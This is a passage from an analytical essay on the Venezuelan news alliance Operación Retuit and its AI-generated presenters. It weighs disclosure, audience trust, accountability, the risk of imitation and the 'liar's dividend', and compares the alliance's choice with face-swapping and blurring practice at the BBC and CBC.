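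Who ran the channel is less certain. Nisos, a private intelligence firm, concluded in *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023) that it was probably a marketing specialist in Venezuela. He had posted a video about the baseball competition several days before House of News posted one with the same wording. His employer had held contracts with a state mining group, but Nisos found no direct tie between the channel and the government, which denied any relationship. Maduro said the videos were "not artificial intelligence" but "popular intelligence". Caracas Chronicles later called such campaigns "government sponsored", which goes further than Nisos's evidence. Nisos also found that House of News had little influence.

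The alliance behind Operación Retuit named its outlets and many of its sources, whereas House of News listed no affiliation with any media organisation, and its baseball figures had no official source to check.

Disclosure is a limited test of whether using a synthetic presenter is right. A few weeks after the House of News affair, Maduro introduced "Sira", an AI presenter, on his own television programme, where it went on to appear often, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* (2023). Viewers knew that Sira was artificial, but that did not tell them whether the scripts were true. La Chama also said truthfully that she was not real, but the news in the videos was more credible than Sira's because of its sources.

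A harder version of the objection is that if independent outlets teach people to accept news from an AI presenter, the next House of News may find a more willing audience. The alliance could reply that the government already had Sira and wouldn't have given it up if journalists had refused to use avatars. An avatar introduced as AI might even make viewers warier of others. There is no evidence from Venezuelan viewers either way. But the risk is greater if people trust the characters and not the sources, and the alliance did encourage some trust in the characters. At the conference, El Pana said their Venezuelan accents and ordinary looks were meant to do this.

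### Do people trust an AI presenter?

The experiments disagree. In *Artificial intelligence versus human news anchors* (Breviglieri, Guerreiro and Loureiro), 152 people watched a video with an AI presenter and 154 watched the same video with a human presenter. The two groups reported similar trust, but only the AI presenter's group also received a description of a personalised news service. If people liked the idea of that service, it could have hidden a loss of trust in the presenter.

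*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) did find a loss of credibility. In one of its studies, viewers gave a baseline video an average credibility rating of 6.18 and a version with synthetic pictures and narration 5.64, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The paper reports a rank-biserial correlation of 0.24, which means that if one viewer were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the baseline video would give the higher rating about 62 per cent of the time, with ties split evenly. The effect is noticeable, but many people who saw the synthetic version found it more credible than others found the baseline.

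The timing of disclosure may matter more than the use of AI itself. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) reports preliminary results from 997 people who read news with different bylines. Saying at the start that AI had written or helped to write a story did not significantly affect its credibility, but revealing hidden AI use afterwards significantly lowered the credibility of both the story and its source.

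If this holds for video, the opening statement in Operación Retuit was a good decision. But about half of the episodes that Bragança transcribed had no spoken disclosure. Unless there was a caption, someone who saw one of those episodes first might have learned only later that the presenters were AI-generated. Channel 4 in Britain delayed disclosure on purpose in October 2025, when the presenter of a documentary about AI and jobs told viewers that it did not exist and had never been on location, according to IBC, a broadcasting trade organisation. That programme was meant to surprise its viewers, but surprising them in this way would be a serious mistake for a newsroom asking people to believe reports of killings.

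More detailed disclosure can reduce trust, though. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no AI notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed notice. Both notices led readers to check sources more often, and the detailed one had the stronger effect. A study of 40 people is suggestive at best, but an outlet with good sources should want readers to check them. In Venezuela, the blocking of news sites made checking harder.

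These experiments all compare an AI presenter with a human one, or an AI notice with no notice. Venezuelans had a different choice in August 2024, because a human presenter inside the country was barely an option. A more useful comparison would be with an unsigned article, a captioned video or the state news. Fear could also change the results in either direction. People may accept an artificial presenter if they know why reporters are hiding, but those who remember House of News may distrust any newsreader that looks slightly wrong.

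The panel's chair asked Huertas whether he had measured how people reacted to the avatars. He had figures for exposure, including the estimate of 41 million from Brand24, a tool that tracks mentions on social media. La Chama told the conference that the first video had 400,000 views in a little over a day. Huertas offered an anecdote about trust, saying that people sometimes came up after talks like this one to ask whether the two presenters were on Zoom.

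Those people had just heard that the avatars were artificial. Huertas probably caused some of the confusion himself by staging his talk as a live conversation in which La Chama teased him about his English. Still, if people at such events can miss the disclosure, someone watching on a phone can miss it too.

### When real footage is called fake

Synthetic media can also help people deny real events, because once everyone knows that video can be faked, a liar can dismiss a genuine recording. Santiago Lyon of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led project on the origins of digital files, raised this problem, known as the "liar's dividend", at the conference.

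Venezuelan officials tried something very similar a year after the avatars' debut. On 2 September 2025 the United States destroyed a speedboat that had left the Venezuelan coast, and President Trump published a video of the strike. The communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that AI had created the video, and Cabello told state television that it looked AI-generated. Reuters reported that its initial checks found no evidence of manipulation, in a story archived by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Then reporters from El Pitazo, one of the outlets in the alliance, spoke to relatives and neighbours in the town of San Juan de Unare, who confirmed that 11 men had died. Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Relatives, friends confirm identities of Venezuelan men killed in US strike* describes their reporting.

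Neither report links the officials' claim to Operación Retuit, and ministers could easily have thought of it without La Chama. The episode is better evidence that a sceptical public still needs reporters who can talk to people in person.

The way the alliance edited its videos creates a narrower risk. It placed real clips, such as the detainee's mother describing the prison food, between shots of synthetic presenters, so anyone who wanted to discredit the mother could say that the programme had admitted its people were not real. Viewers can't tell from a general statement that "our content is" real which faces belong to actual people. A small label on each avatar shot would make this clear, and it would still be there if someone reposted the mother's clip next to those shots.

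### Who answers for La Chama?

A viewer who thinks a newsreader has misled them can normally find out who the newsreader is. La Chama is synthetic, so viewers cannot contact her, and the people who wrote her lines are anonymous. Canavilhas, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI presenting information* that it becomes unclear whether journalists or the technology's developers are responsible for errors.

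The known mistakes in the alliance's scripts look like ordinary editing errors, not obviously caused by software. Human newsreaders also often read words that others have written, and their broadcaster takes responsibility for mistakes. The alliance could take responsibility in the same way, as long as viewers knew whom to contact.

The outlets' names and accounts partly solved this problem. Rueda reported that about 20 news sites posted the programme on their social media accounts, so viewers could see it under a name they already knew. When a script credited Tal Cual or El Pitazo, viewers could also complain to that newsroom about the original report. It is less clear who was responsible for the condensed script. Connectas was the natural choice for handling complaints about it, since it could have offered a corrections address abroad without exposing a writer to arrest.

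Imitation is harder to prevent. The alliance asked people to pass the videos on, and La Chama said at the conference that followers were sharing them with relatives on WhatsApp and Telegram. A forwarded video may not show which account first posted it. Someone could then make a video in which El Pana announces an arrest that never happened or a protest meant as a trap. If the faces came from a commercial catalogue, as Noah's and Daren's did, another subscriber might be able to use the same ones.

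Real presenters have this problem too. In October 2023, Full Fact's *Deepfake videos show BBC presenters promoting alleged Elon Musk investment project* (2023) found altered clips of two BBC journalists advertising a supposed investment scheme. One had more than 36,000 views. The BBC and the presenters themselves could confirm that the videos were fake. The Venezuelan outlets could also have issued a denial, but many people would have needed a VPN to read it on their websites.

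Huertas did not mention any fake copies of La Chama or El Pana in his talk. Nobody asked him about them, so the omission is only weak evidence that none circulated.

Lyon's initiative promotes a possible safeguard called Content Credentials. A publisher attaches signed information about a file's origin, backed by an invisible watermark and a stored fingerprint of the original in case someone strips the information out. The signature normally identifies the creator, which could endanger a reporter in hiding, but Connectas could have signed as an organisation instead. Even then, the system would only have helped viewers who knew to look for the signature.

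### Replaced faces, blurred faces and no faces

Film-makers had used synthetic faces to protect people before Operación Retuit. David France's 2020 documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, about people fleeing anti-gay persecution, placed volunteers' faces over those of people in danger while keeping the original expressions. When one man decided to speak publicly, his digital face dissolved to reveal his own.

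The BBC similarly used face swapping to protect interviewees in a 2022 film about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members keep their identities private. According to Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024), the broadcaster chose it over blurring because blurring hides emotion and can make an innocent person look like a "perpetrator". A narrator explained the technique at the start, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. The method cost extra, and the crew had to film all the key interviews on one day to keep the conditions identical.

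The BBC has since used AI to blend a woman's face and voice with an actor's in *Disclosure: Matched with a Predator*, according to the BBC's *What we're doing with AI*. The BBC's *Safer, smarter storytelling with AI* (2025) calls the approach a "more human, ethical alternative" to blurring and says the actor whose face it uses has consented.

Canada's public broadcaster also considered using an AI-generated face, to hide the identity of a teacher it had interviewed who lost tens of thousands of dollars to an online romance fraud and had not told his family. It decided against it. Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024) explains that editors doubted that a label would keep every viewer from being confused. They did not know how the software company would handle the original footage, and they worried that the generated face might resemble a real person. They also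 disliked inventing identities, because viewers judge personality from a face even when they know it is artificial. CBC News now rules out AI faces and voices for confidential sources and keeps to blurring, silhouettes and altered voices.

The BBC had not studied how viewers reacted to the replaced faces, and CBC News acknowledged that it had no data on whether viewers would be misled. The two broadcasters made opposite guesses, and CBC's was the cautious one for a story in which blurring would be enough.

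Some of CBC's concerns apply less to Operación Retuit. Viewers watch an interviewee's face to judge whether the person is sincere, but a newsreader's face is not evidence for the news. Replacing a face also requires footage of the person at risk, which could leak, whereas an avatar can present the news from a script alone. The software company might still hold the customer's account details and unpublished scripts, so the alliance would have needed to be careful about who opened the account.

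CBC's worry about invented personalities applies more strongly here, because the alliance created its characters to be likeable and familiar. Canavilhas and colleagues distinguish realistic AI presenters from stylised ones that are plainly drawn or animated. A stylised La Chama could have used the same slang and scripts, protected the same reporters and left far less room for confusion. It might have attracted fewer viewers or made reports of deaths seem frivolous. Those are fair reasons for choosing realism, but they concern the audience rather than the reporters' safety.

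The older methods also had drawbacks. A blurred newsreader would have looked sinister, and somebody would still have had to sit in front of the camera. The BBC prefers blurring to pixelation in its guidelines because pixelation can be reversed. A voice actor abroad, speaking over captions and photographs, would have been a good alternative, but a Venezuelan actor might have had relatives in Venezuela and a foreign one would have lacked the accent. Unsigned text was the simplest option and involved no invented person, but short videos spread more easily on social networks.

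The avatars were one of several reasonable choices, and safety alone did not require them. The case for them depends on how much a familiar-looking host increased the audience. The alliance never measured this by comparing an avatar report with a captioned version of the same report.

### Protection and saving money

Newsrooms have usually adopted AI presenters for efficiency, personalisation and innovation, according to a survey by Canavilhas and colleagues. They searched two academic databases in May 2025, followed up references and media reports, and found 20 cases in 14 countries. China's state news agency, Xinhua, which introduced an AI newsreader in 2018, cited lower production costs and a presenter that never gets tired. An Indonesian broadcaster wanted bulletins in several local languages. Operación Retuit is the only case for which the survey lists protecting journalists as the purpose.

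The survey collects known examples, so it can't show how rare protective uses are. A newsroom that is hiding its staff has good reason not to publicize it. The paper also concludes that AI presenters are unlikely to replace human ones in the cases it studied, mainly because the companies describe them as an addition, which they would probably do whether or not they planned to replace anyone.

The motive matters because it changes who benefits. When a safe, profitable broadcaster replaces a newsreader with a synthetic one, it saves a salary and viewers get a presenter they may trust less. In Venezuela, the alliance was trying to avoid putting another person at risk of prison. The Week similarly contrasted Western journalists, who may see AI as a threat to their livelihoods, with Venezuelan journalists, who saw it as protection.

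The two motives can still overlap. Within about three weeks of the launch, the avatars were also presenting in English. This helped reach foreign audiences but had little to do with protecting reporters in Caracas, since a colleague abroad could have recorded that version. An outlet that adopts an avatar in an emergency may also find it cheap enough to keep after the original justification has gone. Operación Retuit provides no evidence on this, because the series seems to have ended while journalists were still being imprisoned.
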